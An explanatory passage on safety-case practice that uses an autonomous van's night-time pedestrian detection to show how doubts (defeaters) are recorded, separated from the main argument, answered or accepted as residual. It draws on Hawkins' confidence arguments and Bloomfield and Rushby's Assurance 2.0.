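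Suppose the testers visit the darker depots and find people in 33 of 150 boxes with scores near 0.05, or 22%. They should enter this in C2 beside the 12%, since an average would hide the difference between depots. The engineers lower the night threshold to 0.02 in C3. The lower threshold can only make the van stop more often, so the single failure in 1,000 is still a cautious figure for the first depot. The failure rate in the darker depots needs its own test before A1 can close. Nobody has measured how often the van will stop unnecessarily at the new threshold, and drivers who lose patience may switch the system off. This new doubt becomes A4, with a link to C3.

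### Paperwork and hidden problems

One objection to keeping two records is the extra paperwork. Hawkins, the first author of the 2011 proposal, now lists paperwork for its own sake among the weaknesses of current practice, along with confirmation bias and arguments written after the fact (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Hawkins expects a better process to help more than new notations or tools.

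Separation can also hide problems. A manager who reads only the van's safety argument sees 8,000 tests and three failures, but only a small numbered mark refers to the problem with the night data. Companies may prefer this, since some of the practitioners feared that defeaters left in an argument, even answered ones, would attract unfair criticism from people who didn't know the method.

Hawkins and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argued that gaps are harder to find in a merged argument, and reported that in their preliminary experience, separation made the main argument shorter and clearer. A fair test would also compare how many faults reviewers find in each form, which they did not do. They accepted that a large safety case may have too many assertions for each to get its own confidence argument, and advised developers to start with those that matter most for reducing risk. The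 van's record covers only three doubts rather than every link in the argument.

Assurance 2.0 better prevents doubts from being hidden. An unanswered defeater leaves the claim it attacks and every claim above it unsupported, so nobody can approve the main argument while ignoring the doubt. Answered defeaters stay in the file, where readers can show or hide them. The van's developers could get much of the same benefit by adding one line under the main claim: "At night, only at the tested depot (see A1)."

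This protection ends when somebody accepts a doubt as residual, because Bloomfield and Rushby exclude residual doubts when they judge whether the argument is sound. They require developers to justify each acceptance, but a developer under pressure could still accept A1 as residual and drop the restriction on night work. So the people who want to release the van should not be the only ones who accept doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish with a written statement of how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided. The evaluators could list every accepted doubt there, with its owner and the event that reopens it.
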